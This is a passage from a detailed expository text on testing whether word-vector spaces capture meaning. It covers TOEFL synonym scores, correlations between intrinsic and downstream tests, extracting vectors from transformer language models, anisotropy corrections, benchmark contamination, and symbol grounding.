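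This method scored 72.5%. Turney then excluded pages where "not" occurred near either word, to avoid picking opposites, and the score rose by one item to 73.75%, or 59 items. The same change gained two items on the 50-item test for students of English. Even if the change never turned a right answer into a wrong one, three extra right answers across both tests could easily be due to luck.

Web counts therefore beat LSA by 7.5 items without building a space. Does that mean LSA's dimensions were pointless? The comparison changes both the method and the text, so it can't settle the question alone. It helps to put it next to scores that share one or the other:

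| Text | Method | TOEFL score |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, 4.6 million words | Shared passages | 33% |
| Encyclopedia | LSA's table without reduction | 37% |
| Encyclopedia | LSA, about 300 dimensions | 64% |
| Encyclopedia | PPMI vectors, best settings | 72.5% |
| British National Corpus, 90 million words | PPMI vectors, best settings | 85% |
| Web, 350 million pages | Same page | 62.5% |
| Web | Within ten words | 72.5% |
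| Web | Within ten words, no "not" nearby | 73.75% |

On the same encyclopedia text, LSA scores about 30 points higher than counting shared passages, so the method matters a great deal when text is scarce. But moving from the encyclopedia to the web raises the score of a simple page count by about as much, although the two counts differ slightly because the encyclopedia version doesn't divide by the alternative's frequency. On the web, counting within ten words instead of whole pages adds more points than the gap between LSA and the same-page count.

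Turney suspects that web counts succeed through "brute force", and that LSA's strength is doing fairly well with relatively little text. Compressing the table fills gaps in the evidence, and a large enough corpus has fewer gaps to fill. Recchia and Jones (2009) examined this directly in *More data trumps smarter algorithms*, controlling for confounds in the earlier comparisons. They found that simple co-occurrence scores keep improving as the amount of text becomes extremely large. With that much text, the scores agreed better with human similarity ratings than publicly available versions of several more complex models did.

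Simple counts do well when text is unlimited, but that doesn't make them equal to vectors on the same text. Freitag and colleagues point to two similar results, 81.3% for co-occurrence counts on the 80 items and 82% for Ehlert's comparison of contexts on the 300-item version, but the counts needed a corpus about 200 times as large. Freitag and colleagues also report that Ehlert found comparing contexts better than direct counts when the amount of text was fixed.

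So LSA's 64.4% is weak evidence for dimension reduction, because other methods can reach it without reducing dimensions. The same table scored much lower before reduction, which is better evidence. Anyone proposing a new method should likewise run a co-occurrence baseline on that method's own corpus, as well as quoting the best published score.

### Reading the table of published scores

ACL's table of TOEFL results has 28 methods, plus random guessing and the human average. These are some of the entries:

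| Method | Year of experiment | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik's measure, using WordNet | 2003 | 20.3% | 12.9–31.8% |
| LSA | 1997 | 64.4% | 52.9–74.8% |
| Web counts | 2001 | 73.75% | 62.7–83.0% |
| Thesaurus measure | 2003 | 78.75% | 68.2–87.1% |
| PPMI vectors | 2007 | 85.0% | 75.3–92.0% |
| GloVe | 2019 | 90.0% | 81.2–95.6% |
| LSA (another version) | 2003 | 92.5% | 84.4–97.2% |
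| Combination of several methods | 2003 | 97.5% | 91.3–99.7% |
| SVD vectors with Caron's exponent | 2012 | 100% | 96.3–100% (one-sided) |

The intervals are so wide that most of the ranking is uncertain. The interval for PPMI vectors contains the scores of twelve other methods, from 76.25% to 90%. Some of these differences may be real, but showing that would require comparing the methods' answers to each question.

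The two LSA entries are 28 points apart, a larger gap than between LSA in 1997 and PPMI vectors in 2007, and their intervals don't overlap. ACL warns that a difference between two corpus-based systems may come from their corpora, and settings can matter as much. Each row in the table is therefore a score for one method with one corpus and one set of choices, and neither 64% nor 92.5% is the score for LSA in general.

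Some rows have other caveats. Some methods may have been tuned on the TOEFL items, and ACL leaves it to readers to check the original papers. Resnik's measure scored below chance partly because it was designed for nouns, while the test also has verbs and adjectives. The combined method uses hand-made resources as well as text. The table is best used as a rough guide to what is possible. A new corpus-based method that scored 65% would be unremarkable, and one that scored 88% would be good but hard to rank against methods with similar scores.

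### Do semantic tests agree with one another?

If semantic tests all measured the same quality, they should rank sets of word vectors in roughly the same order. *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six sets of 50-dimensional vectors, all built from similar versions of Wikipedia, on 14 datasets. The six methods were GloVe; CBOW, the form of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours; C&W, an earlier neural model; TSCCA and Hellinger PCA, which compress co-occurrence counts in different ways; and random projection, which compresses them crudely by multiplying them by random numbers.

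The table shows four of the semantic tests and two practical tasks. The MEN and noun typicality scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Noun typicality measures how well a noun fits as the subject or object of a verb. For example, "people" fits "eat" better as a subject than as an object.

| Vectors | MEN | TOEFL | Category clustering | Noun typicality | Chunking | Sentiment |
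|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 70.7 | 66.7 | 85.2 | 24.1 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 64.6 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 27.0 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| C&W | 57.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 28.3 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| TSCCA | 56.7 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 31.0 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Hellinger PCA | 21.3 | 54.2 | 42.0 | −2.5 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 11.3 | 51.4 | 29.6 | −8.5 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

CBOW came first on 10 of the 14 datasets and random projection came last on 13, so the tests agree on which sets of vectors are clearly good or clearly bad, but they agree less about the rest. MEN and TOEFL rank the six sets of vectors in nearly the same order (ρ = .90), but the correlation between MEN and noun typicality is only .43, and CBOW drops to fourth on noun typicality. GloVe came first on TOEFL, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 72 questions after those with missing words were removed, so it led CBOW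 by only two questions.

Random projection, a useful baseline here, got 51% of the TOEFL items right, about twice the chance level, but its correlation with the MEN ratings was only .11. Vectors can therefore score well above chance on TOEFL and still do very poorly on ratings.

Schnabel and colleagues also had people judge the vectors directly. For each of 100 words, they took the first, fifth and fiftieth nearest neighbours from each of the six spaces and asked which was most similar to it. The overall ranking matched the one from the datasets, which gives some support for relying on published ratings. But CBOW's advantage was mainly in the first neighbour, and GloVe was ahead by the fiftieth.

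In another test, people saw a word, its two nearest neighbours and an intruder from further away, and had to spot the intruder. This time TSCCA had the highest average, though its lead over CBOW and GloVe was not significant. A space can apparently have sensible groups of neighbours even if its individual neighbours are not the best.

### From semantic tests to practical tasks

A downstream task is a practical use of the vectors, such as classifying text. Schnabel and colleagues tried two. In chunking, a program divides sentences into phrases, using the vectors as extra information about each word. In sentiment classification, a program uses the weighted sum of a film review's word vectors to classify the review as favourable or not.

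The six sets of vectors ranked similarly on sentiment and on MEN, with a correlation of .83. With so few sets, even a correlation this high is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = .058). Much of it comes from the two worst sets, and without them the correlation falls to .40.

For chunking, the correlation with MEN was only .12. The chunking scores were all within a quarter of a point of one another, yet C&W was significantly better than every set but TSCCA. The test set has many sentences, so even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

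Chunking without any vectors scored 93.78, so the best vectors added only a third of a point. For sentiment, giving the program just the words in each review scored 88.9, compared with 75.8 for the best vectors. Fifty numbers per review can't hold as much detail as thousands of word counts. All six sets of vectors did worse than using none, which a ranking of the vectors alone would not show.

Schnabel and colleagues conclude that no downstream task should be used as a proxy for general quality. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, go further and report that, on most sets of similarity ratings, vectors that score higher tend to do worse on downstream tasks. They trained word2vec on 3.8 billion words with nine window sizes, from 1 to 30 words on each side, and kept the other settings fixed. They then tested the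 vectors on chunking, labelling parts of speech, and finding names of people, places and organisations.

| Test | Window of 1 | Window of 5 | Window of 30 | Correlation with chunking | with names | with parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | .671 | .704 | .724 | −.98 | −.83 | −.97 |
| WordSim-353 | .621 | .673 | .698 | −.90 | −.75 | −.88 |
| MTurk-771 | .589 | .606 | .593 | .28 | .37 | .27 |
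| SimLex-999 | .344 | .314 | .271 | 1.00 | .85 | .98 |

All three tasks worked best with the smallest window. Scores on six of the eight sets of ratings were higher with wider windows and correlated negatively with performance on every task, so choosing a window at random would have been better than using those ratings. SimLex-999 was the exception. Chiu and colleagues explain that wide windows help on ratings that reward association, while narrow windows capture a word's role in the sentence, which matters for labelling.

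The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When they split WordSim-353 into related and similar pairs, wide windows still scored higher on both halves, though the gain was much smaller for similar pairs (.75 to .78) than for related pairs (.54 to .65).

The correlations of −.98 and 1.00 are also limited because only the window varied. Each mainly measures whether the same kind of window works best for both the test and the task. That is what someone choosing a window needs to know, but it doesn't show that vectors with higher MEN scores from a better algorithm or a larger corpus would be worse at chunking.

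Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, varied the models instead. They collected 19 sets of word vectors from five families, including GloVe and word2vec, and made a second version of each by removing the directions that its vectors have most in common. They used the average vector of each sentence in ten classification tasks, then correlated the models' scores on these with their scores on nine sets of ratings. All 90 correlations were positive. Here are some of them:

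| Test | Purpose of a citation | Film reviews (MR) | Film reviews (SST2) | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | .63 | .44 | .42 | .09 |
| SimLex-999 | .68 | .48 | .47 | .15 |
| Rare Word ratings | .76 | .75 | .82 | .13 |
| EvalRank | .90 | .88 | .92 | .26 |

SimLex-999 is now only slightly better than WordSim-353 at predicting practical performance. Its advantage in Chiu and colleagues' study probably came from the choice of tasks and the focus on context windows, so it isn't a better guide in general.

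EvalRank, in the last row, is Wang and colleagues' own test. It keeps only the top-rated quarter of pairs from 13 datasets and ignores the rest, on the grounds that practical tasks depend on keeping similar words close, and rarely on whether one unrelated pair is further apart than another. For each word, the program ranks about 22,000 others by cosine and notes the position of its partner. The score is the mean reciprocal rank,

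MRR = (1/m) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ,

where m is the number of pairs, counted in both directions. Partners at ranks 1, 4 and 20 would give (1 + .25 + .05)/3, or .43. The test is hard. The best of four popular sets of vectors, fastText, scored .17.

EvalRank correlated above .8 with five of the ten tasks. This support is narrower than it sounds because four of the ten tasks are about sentiment, and three of those use sentences from the same collection of film reviews. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, MEN had a higher correlation than EvalRank (.71 compared with .61).

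Including an adjusted copy of each set of vectors may also have helped EvalRank. Wang and colleagues argue that such adjustments raise scores on similarity ratings without improving practical performance. If so, the adjusted copies lower the correlation between those scores and practical performance. Including them is a fair way to test whether similarity ratings can mislead, but the correlations for EvalRank and for the ratings might be closer with only the 19 original sets.

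They write that only one set of ratings correlates strongly with any task, which is true only if "strongly" means above .8. By the .6 threshold they use for EvalRank, all nine sets correlate strongly with the citation task. Ratings were therefore a mediocre but not useless guide in this study.

Other tests can predict practical performance better. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) found that analogy questions gave the most reliable correlations with downstream tasks, especially sentiment analysis, and that sorting words into categories also did well. The analogy result is a little surprising, given how often excluding the input words and picking a near neighbour gives the right answer. A test can predict performance without measuring what its designers intended, perhaps because vectors that work well in practice also tend to have sensible neighbours. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues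 (2015) also got strong correlations by measuring how well the dimensions of a space match features from hand-made dictionaries.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies, mostly of newer kinds of vectors, have found the same dependence on the task. In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025), scores on tests of sentence meaning correlated weakly and sometimes negatively with how well the vectors helped to judge machine translations. The correlation was −.52 in one comparison.

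*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether closeness between two African languages' vectors predicts how well a model trained on a task in one language performs in the other. One measure of closeness was how often the top-ranked match was the correct one. For finding names, its correlation with performance was .56 and .53 for two language models but .20 for a third. With 132 language pairs, even the .20 was significant. For sentiment there were only 30 pairs, and correlations of up to .32 were not significant. Statistical significance therefore indicates little about whether the measure would be useful for choosing a model.

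The distinction between similarity and association explains some of the variation. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) scored both properties in programs that sort texts by topic, then tested the programs on three tasks. Each score predicted performance on tasks that needed the property it measured, but not on tasks that needed the other. The difference between the two scores was the only single measure that predicted performance on all three tasks. On a search task that depends on synonyms, a model that scored much higher on similarity than on association did better than one that scored high on both. This is consistent with Chiu and colleagues' result for SimLex-999, and it suggests reporting the two scores separately instead of averaging them.

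The highest recent correlation with performance, up to .97, comes from *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), which measures how much the nearest neighbours of queries overlap with those of their correct answers. The measure uses pairs from the task it is predicting, such as questions and their answers. It may therefore help to explain why a model succeeds, but it can't replace a test on separate material.

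Faruqui and colleagues advise anyone who wants vectors for a particular task to compare them on that task. A few hundred labelled examples, a paired test and a baseline without vectors will usually be more informative than another set of ratings. But as a test of whether the space captures meaning, a downstream score has the same weakness as the other scores, because a classifier can succeed by using word frequency, grammar or topic.

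## Testing vectors taken from neural language models

Word2vec and GloVe, like LSA, produce one vector per word, so all the tests described so far work on them unchanged. Language models such as BERT and GPT instead represent each occurrence of a word separately (Apidianaki, 2023), so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about loans and another in a sentence about rivers. A list of word pairs contains no sentences, so the tester has to decide which of the model's many vectors for "bank" to use before computing cosines.

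### From many vectors to one

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each. Each layer then adjusts every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that a transformer therefore has two kinds of vector for a word, a fixed one at the bottom of the stack and contextual ones in the layers above.

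To get a single vector for a word, testers usually collect some sentences that contain it, run them through the model and average:

v(w) = (1 / (M × |L|)) Σₛ Σₗ hₗ(w, s).

hₗ(w, s) is the vector of word w in sentence s at layer l, M is the number of sentences and |L| is the number of layers included. If the program splits the word into several tokens, hₗ(w, s) is the average of their vectors.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared 24 versions of this recipe on BERT models for six languages. Their tests included Multi-SimLex, a multilingual successor to SimLex-999 with 1,888 pairs per language, and the BATS analogies. These are some of the English scores for single layers, with each word averaged over up to 100 sentences:

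| Layer | Similarity ratings (ρ) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed vectors) | .503 | .220 |
| 1 | .513 | .272 |
| 4 | .505 | .293 |
| 9 | .361 | .171 |
| 12 (last) | .390 | .229 |

The choice of layer alone changed the correlation with the ratings by .15, while switching to a larger BERT raised the best score from .518 to .531. Averaging several lower layers did better than using any single layer, but the best number to include depended on the test. For English, adding layers above the fourth steadily lowered the score on ratings and raised it on analogies.

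The other choices mattered less. Averaging over sentences beat feeding in the word alone, but 100 sentences were barely better than ten. BERT adds special tokens to mark the start and end of its input, and including their vectors in the average lowered the scores.

The best BERT vectors beat fastText, which has one vector per word, on the English ratings and analogies. But they were the best of many ways of extracting vectors from BERT, while fastText had no comparable tuning and was trained on different text.

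### Feeding in a word by itself

Many testers skip the sentences and feed in the bare word, which can go badly wrong. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven embedding models, which are networks built to turn texts into vectors for search and similar uses. Adding a few words before the test word changed the scores a great deal. The table shows correlations with SimLex-999 for four of the models:

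| Model | Bare word | "meaning:" before the word | Best of eight formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | .600 | .667 | .692 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | .502 | .671 | .671 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | .286 | .530 | .567 |
| Voyage AI voyage-3 | −.071 | .457 | .587 |

A tester who used bare words would conclude that voyage-3 contains no information about similarity. Just adding a space before each word lowered the WordSim-353 score of OpenAI's larger model from .723 to .551.

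The last column is somewhat inflated because Ranjan used the test scores to pick the best format for each model. But "meaning:" beat the bare word for all seven models on SimLex-999. Its average gain was .17, compared with .20 for the best format, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on picking a format for each model.

Ranjan calls the score of .692 a record for vectors that use no outside knowledge, compared with .48 for the best static vectors. However, the Cambridge page had already listed .56 for a model trained on ordinary text. It is also doubtful that the new models learned only from text, since some open embedding models train on sentence pairs that people have labelled, and the companies don't disclose how they train theirs. So although the .692 is good evidence about the models, it only weakly supports the distributional hypothesis.

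Models such as GPT and Llama read from left to right, so a token's vector can reflect only what comes before it, and useful context must precede the word. A word entered into GPT-2 without context also occupies the first position in the input, where nearly all vectors look alike. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found an average cosine similarity above .99 between tokens in that position, compared with .62 elsewhere.

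This may help explain some poor results for large models. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) took last-layer vectors for words without context and tested them on BATS with the offset method. Llama 3 answered 5% of the analogies correctly, compared with 35% for GloVe and 41% for OpenAI's embedding model ADA-002. These scores don't establish that Llama 3 captures less about word meaning than GloVe, because the 5% reflects only one way of extracting vectors. The BERT results suggest that using other layers and some context could change it considerably.

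Another option is to supply a description. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gives a language model examples of WordNet descriptions followed by the words they describe, then derives vectors from the model. Descriptions make the intended sense clear, but they also add lexicographers' written knowledge, so the vectors no longer come from the model alone.

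Some tests don't need a single vector per word. CoSimLex contains human ratings of how similar two words are within a particular passage. *CALE* (2025) runs the passage through the model twice, marking one word the first time and the other the second, and compares the resulting vectors. One version of the task is to predict how the similarity changes when the same two words appear in another passage. Only contextual vectors can capture this change, because in a static space the two words are equally similar in every passage.

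### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

In many language models, the vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words have high cosines. Researchers call this anisotropy. A high average cosine does not necessarily ruin a test that depends only on how the cosines rank. But a few dimensions with very large values can also determine that ranking, which is a more serious problem.

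Take three invented vectors: "cup" (10, 1, 0), "mug" (3, 1, 0) and "cloud" (10, 0, 1). Suppose that the first number reflects a word's position in the sentence and the other two reflect meaning. The raw cosines put "cup" closer to "cloud" than to "mug":

| Pair | Raw cosine | After standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | .975 | .45 |
| cup, cloud | .990 | −.33 |

Standardisation subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation:

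zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

In the example, the averages across the vocabulary are 6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Once all three dimensions are on the same scale, "mug" is the closer word. The averages and standard deviations should come from a large sample of text, because if they came only from the test words, each word's vector would depend on which other words were in the test.

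A single dimension can also dominate the cosine in real models. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each dimension contributed. In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one dimension out of 768 supplied over 99% of the average cosine. They then removed the dimension that contributed most from each of several models and compared the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, compared with 99.8% in word2vec.

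The large dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the input. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero hardly changed the models' word predictions. A raw cosine can therefore depend mostly on dimensions that barely affect the model's predictions.

### Corrections and their effects

Besides standardising, testers can subtract the average vector and remove the few directions along which the vectors vary most, a method known as all-but-the-top. They can also replace the numbers in each vector with their ranks, so that a huge value counts only as the top rank.

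Timkey and van Schijndel tried these corrections on four sets of word ratings, including SimLex-999. Standardisation worked best, improving the correlations in all but the early layers of BERT. All-but-the-top generally helped too, but it left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with poor scores. Its effect also depended heavily on how many directions it removed.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the effect on 19 models using seven sets of sentence pairs. Nine of the models were crowded, meaning that one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. (With 768 dimensions, an even spread would give each about 0.13%.) The scores are average rank correlations between the cosines and the answer keys:

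| Directions removed | Nine crowded models | Ten well-spread models |
|---|---|---|
| None | .324 | .602 |
| One | .364 | – |
| Ten | .417 | about .588 |

Comparing ranks instead of removing directions raised the crowded models' average by .053. When Parupudi removed ten random directions instead, other measures' advantage over cosine barely changed, so the improvement came from removing the leading directions in particular. In the well-spread models, the leading directions carried useful information, and removing them slightly hurt performance. A correction is therefore another setting to choose before the final test. The share of variance in the largest dimension is easy to calculate and indicates whether a correction is likely to help.

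Crowding also makes it harder to tell which layer to use. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) reports that earlier studies disagreed. One found that early layers were best for word similarity, while another found that later layers did better when averaged over many sentences. Vulić and colleagues concluded that knowledge of words is mainly in the lower layers, but they used ordinary cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, later layers matched human ratings at least as well as the middle ones, so a few dimensions may have been hiding the information in those later layers.

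Layers still differ after correction. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), a 2024 study that used corrected cosines found that information about word meaning in Llama 2 peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming a smooth progression from wording in the early layers to meaning in the later ones. Choosing the layer for each model on a separate tuning task is safer than copying a layer number from another study.

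### Asking the model instead

A tester can also ask a language model the question in words, as Martínez and colleagues did with the TOEFL items. This tests the whole system, including its ability to follow instructions, and can give a very different result from testing the vectors.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared the two methods on 2,539 sets of three words. People had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and the score is how often the model agreed with the majority. For the vectors, the model's choice was the word with the higher cosine. These are some of the results for models trained to follow instructions, with their size in billions of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training):

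| Model | Size | Vectors, best layer | Answers in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | .80 | .44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | .80 | .48 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | .81 | .69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | .82 | .82 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | .82 | .83 |

Guessing would score .50, and individual people scored .82 for agreement with the majority. The smallest models' answers were no better than guesses, although their vectors scored close to the human figure. Very few of these answers were invalid, so formatting errors can't explain the gap. Four OpenELM models never gave a valid answer and scored zero, yet their vectors scored between .77 and .81.

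Linhardt and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same words they scored it on, but with over 2,500 items this should raise the vector scores by only a point or two.

Only the cosines between a model's vectors test its vector space, because the model's answers can be better or worse than its vectors suggest. The model may be unable to use the information that a cosine picks up, and it can also work out an answer in ways that the tested layer doesn't show. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), for example, five language models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. The larger models' ratings were more like people's, but this finding is about their answers, not the distances between their vectors.

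Both methods still depend on how the raters interpreted the task. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer in meaning to "cat", while the vectors of every model without instruction training gave "rat". That answer was scored as wrong, but it would have been correct under the SimLex instructions, because "rat" is similar to "cat" while "meow" is only associated with it.

### When the test is in the training text

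Landauer and Dumais could be fairly sure that their encyclopedia didn't contain the TOEFL answer key, but nobody can assume the same about a language model's training data when it covers a large part of the web. SimLex-999 and its ratings are free to download. The TOEFL items are harder to get, but ACL prints the "levied" item with its solution, so tests of language models should leave out at least that item.

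*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several forms of contamination: copies of the test files, blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the items, and training exercises that resemble them. Some developers also deliberately add test items to the training data to raise their models' scores.

The most direct check is to search the training text for the items, but *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that this requires access to all the text and can miss reworded items. Another check is to give the model part of an item and see whether it can complete it. A third is to test it on reworded items, since a model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions.

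In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 20 benchmarks in November 2026. They found that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion by comparing original items with reworded ones. Model rankings on the two versions had a correlation of .997, and only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark had clear signs of unequal contamination. The two findings are compatible if most models have seen about the same test items and a few have seen many more. Rewording might also miss some contamination, because a model could remember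 the answer to a question even when the question is reworded. Neither result makes the scores trustworthy, because contamination that affects all models equally still inflates every model's score.

These studies mostly concern questions that a model answers in words. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which tested psychological questionnaires, is a closer parallel to word ratings. Contamination was stronger for widely used questionnaires and generally increased with model size within the same family. By analogy, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 are more likely to be contaminated than an obscure set of ratings.

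Rewording doesn't work for word pairs, because replacing "automobile" creates a different item. The best remedy is to collect ratings for new pairs under the original instructions and keep them off the web until the test is over. If a model does much worse on these than on equally difficult old pairs, it has likely memorized the old ratings. Contamination probably affects cosines less than answers, because training on text that reports a pair's rating as 9.0 doesn't necessarily move the two words' vectors closer together. The exception is an embedding model trained directly on the rated pairs, since that training would adjust the distances to match the ratings.

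### Benchmarks for embedding models

Developers now test embedding models mainly on large collections of tasks. *MTEB* (2022) introduced the best known of these, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers eight types of task, including retrieval, clustering and classification, in 112 languages. In nearly 5,000 experiments with over 30 models, no model was best at every task.

*MMTEB* (2025) describes its successor, which has more than 500 tasks and covers more than 1,000 languages. Running all of them would take a lot of computation, so the retrieval tasks use smaller collections of documents. The designers kept the irrelevant documents most easily mistaken for relevant ones, because removing documents at random would make the relevant ones easier to find.

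As of early 2025, embedding models built on language models with about seven billion parameters scored best in English. Smaller models based on XLM-R Large, which was trained on many languages, beat them on multilingual tests and on tests in languages with little available text. An overall English ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing vectors for a minor Indian language, for example. MMTEB includes separate benchmarks for Indian and European languages.

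Because these benchmarks are large, their scores depend less on which items happen to be included. But the tasks are public, so contamination is a risk here too. A score can also change with the software or the version of a task, and *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes the maintainers' efforts to keep results reproducible as the collection grows.

Some tasks train a small classifier on the vectors. The classifier can learn things that the vectors' distances don't show, but it can also score well above chance when the vectors hold no meaning. Vulić and colleagues trained a network to sort word pairs into five equally common classes, such as synonyms and opposites. With random vectors it scored .473 in English, while guessing would score about .20. Any task with a trained classifier therefore needs a random-vector baseline.

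The benchmarks also consist mostly of sentences and longer texts. Doing well on them doesn't guarantee sensible vectors for single words, as Ranjan's results for bare words suggest. Anyone who wants to know whether an embedding model captures word meaning should still run a word-level test, and report the exact text given to the model along with the score.

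## What a good score shows about meaning

Suppose that a space has passed its test fairly. The researcher fixed the settings in advance, the score is well above the baselines, and the answers were not in the training text. Concluding that the space captures meaning still takes an argument, which might go like this:

1. The space gives right answers to items that played no part in building it.
2. It does so because words that are closer in the space are closer in meaning.
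3. A space in which closeness follows meaning captures what the words mean.

Careful testing shows only that the word-vector space really does get the answers right. The closeness between vectors that produces those answers might reflect something other than meaning, such as grammar. Even if it does reflect meaning, knowing which words are close may be a small part of knowing what they mean.

Vocabulary tests work for people because someone who can recognize a word's synonym usually knows other things about the word too. A student who picks "imposed" for "levied" can usually also say who levies taxes, and would notice that "levy a chair" is odd. These abilities may not go together in a vector space, and a synonym score can't show whether they do.

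### Two readings of the 1997 result

Landauer and Dumais offered two interpretations of LSA's TOEFL score. The conservative one is that statistics about how words are used contain a substantial part of the information needed for a vocabulary test. The radical one is that LSA's method resembles an important mechanism by which people acquire all kinds of knowledge.

On a conservative reading, a good score shows that the text contains information that can be used to answer the test questions, and this claim needs little evidence beyond the score. LSA had no dictionary, grammar or pictures, so the information behind its right answers must have come from the encyclopedia. Landauer and Dumais point out that this is not trivial, because many theorists had supposed that learning a language requires specialised knowledge from the start. Later programs that learned from the same text and scored higher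 strengthen the conclusion.

The score is weak evidence for the radical reading, which is a claim about people. A program that counts web pages and uses no vectors came within two items of LSA on the same test. If such different programs can score alike, a tie between LSA and a group of students is little evidence that they work alike. Landauer and Dumais agree that a model could solve the same problem as a person, from the same data, in a different way. They ask for both observations or experiments showing that the model's constraints influence learners, and a simulation showing that those constraints produce human-like learning from a natural body of text.

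They also warn that the experiments might fail even if the theory is right. They compare the problem to a frame of three beams, which can swing freely when bolted at only two corners but are held rigid by a third bolt. Constraints on word meaning may likewise have no visible effect until thousands of them act together. If so, an experiment could show that people use a particular constraint, but not that they don't. This may be true, but it makes the radical reading hard to refute.

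They propose looking for other effects that the theory predicts. This is especially important here because, by their own account, LSA began as a retrieval method, the vocabulary simulations followed, and the theory came last, to explain why the simulations worked. Priming, which they simulated, is one such effect. Differences between the models' results and people's also matter, such as LSA's choice of "nurse" over "doctor", or the rare words that were hard for students but not for vectors built from billions of words.

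Bullinaria and Levy make a weaker argument about people. They suggest that if simple procedures can extract useful meanings from co-occurrence, evolution has plausibly equipped people to use the same statistics. They imagine a learner who keeps updating co-occurrence counts, turns them into a representation, and then refines it with instruction or a dictionary. Their argument makes the radical reading more plausible, but people could have this ability and still learn most words in other ways, for instance by hearing a parent name something they are both looking at. In 1998 Landauer and colleagues called the case for or against LSA's psychological reality "certainly still open".

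### Words defined only by other words

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, describe a traveller who lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language and tries to read a sign. The traveller looks up the first word, then the words in its definition, and so on, but never learns what the sign means. Glenberg and Robertson adapted the story from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 called this the symbol grounding problem. A vector space resembles that dictionary, except that it relates words to each other by distances instead of definitions.

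Landauer and colleagues partly concede the point, calling LSA's representation of reality "somewhat sterile and bloodless" and comparing the most it could know about the world to "a well-read nun's knowledge of sex". The comparison is also a defence, since the nun has learned a great deal without the experience. But it overstates what LSA could know, because the nun, unlike LSA, has a body and can relate what she reads to other things she has felt.

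Landauer and Dumais proposed adding pictures to the table as extra columns. Text alone already places "rabbit" close to "furry" and "animal", so a few pictures with and without rabbits should be enough to connect the word to actual rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson objected that nobody had built this, and that someone would first have to tell the program which pictures contained rabbits. The second objection is weaker now. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online, without anyone labeling which images contained rabbits. But CLIP learns from images, so its success doesn't help defend a space built only from text.

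Glenberg and Robertson also had 24 students rate how sensible sentences were, from 1 to 7, in 18 scenarios. In one scenario, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. Leaves would work, although few people have tried them, and water would not. The averages below include two columns of cosines from an LSA space built on school reading. One compares the whole sentence with the scene before it, and the other compares the two key words, such as "pillow" and "leaves".

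| Version | Example | Sentence and scene | Key words | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | leaves | .42 | .06 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Unworkable | water | .43 | .06 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Familiar | clothes | .43 | .25 | 6.1–6.5 |

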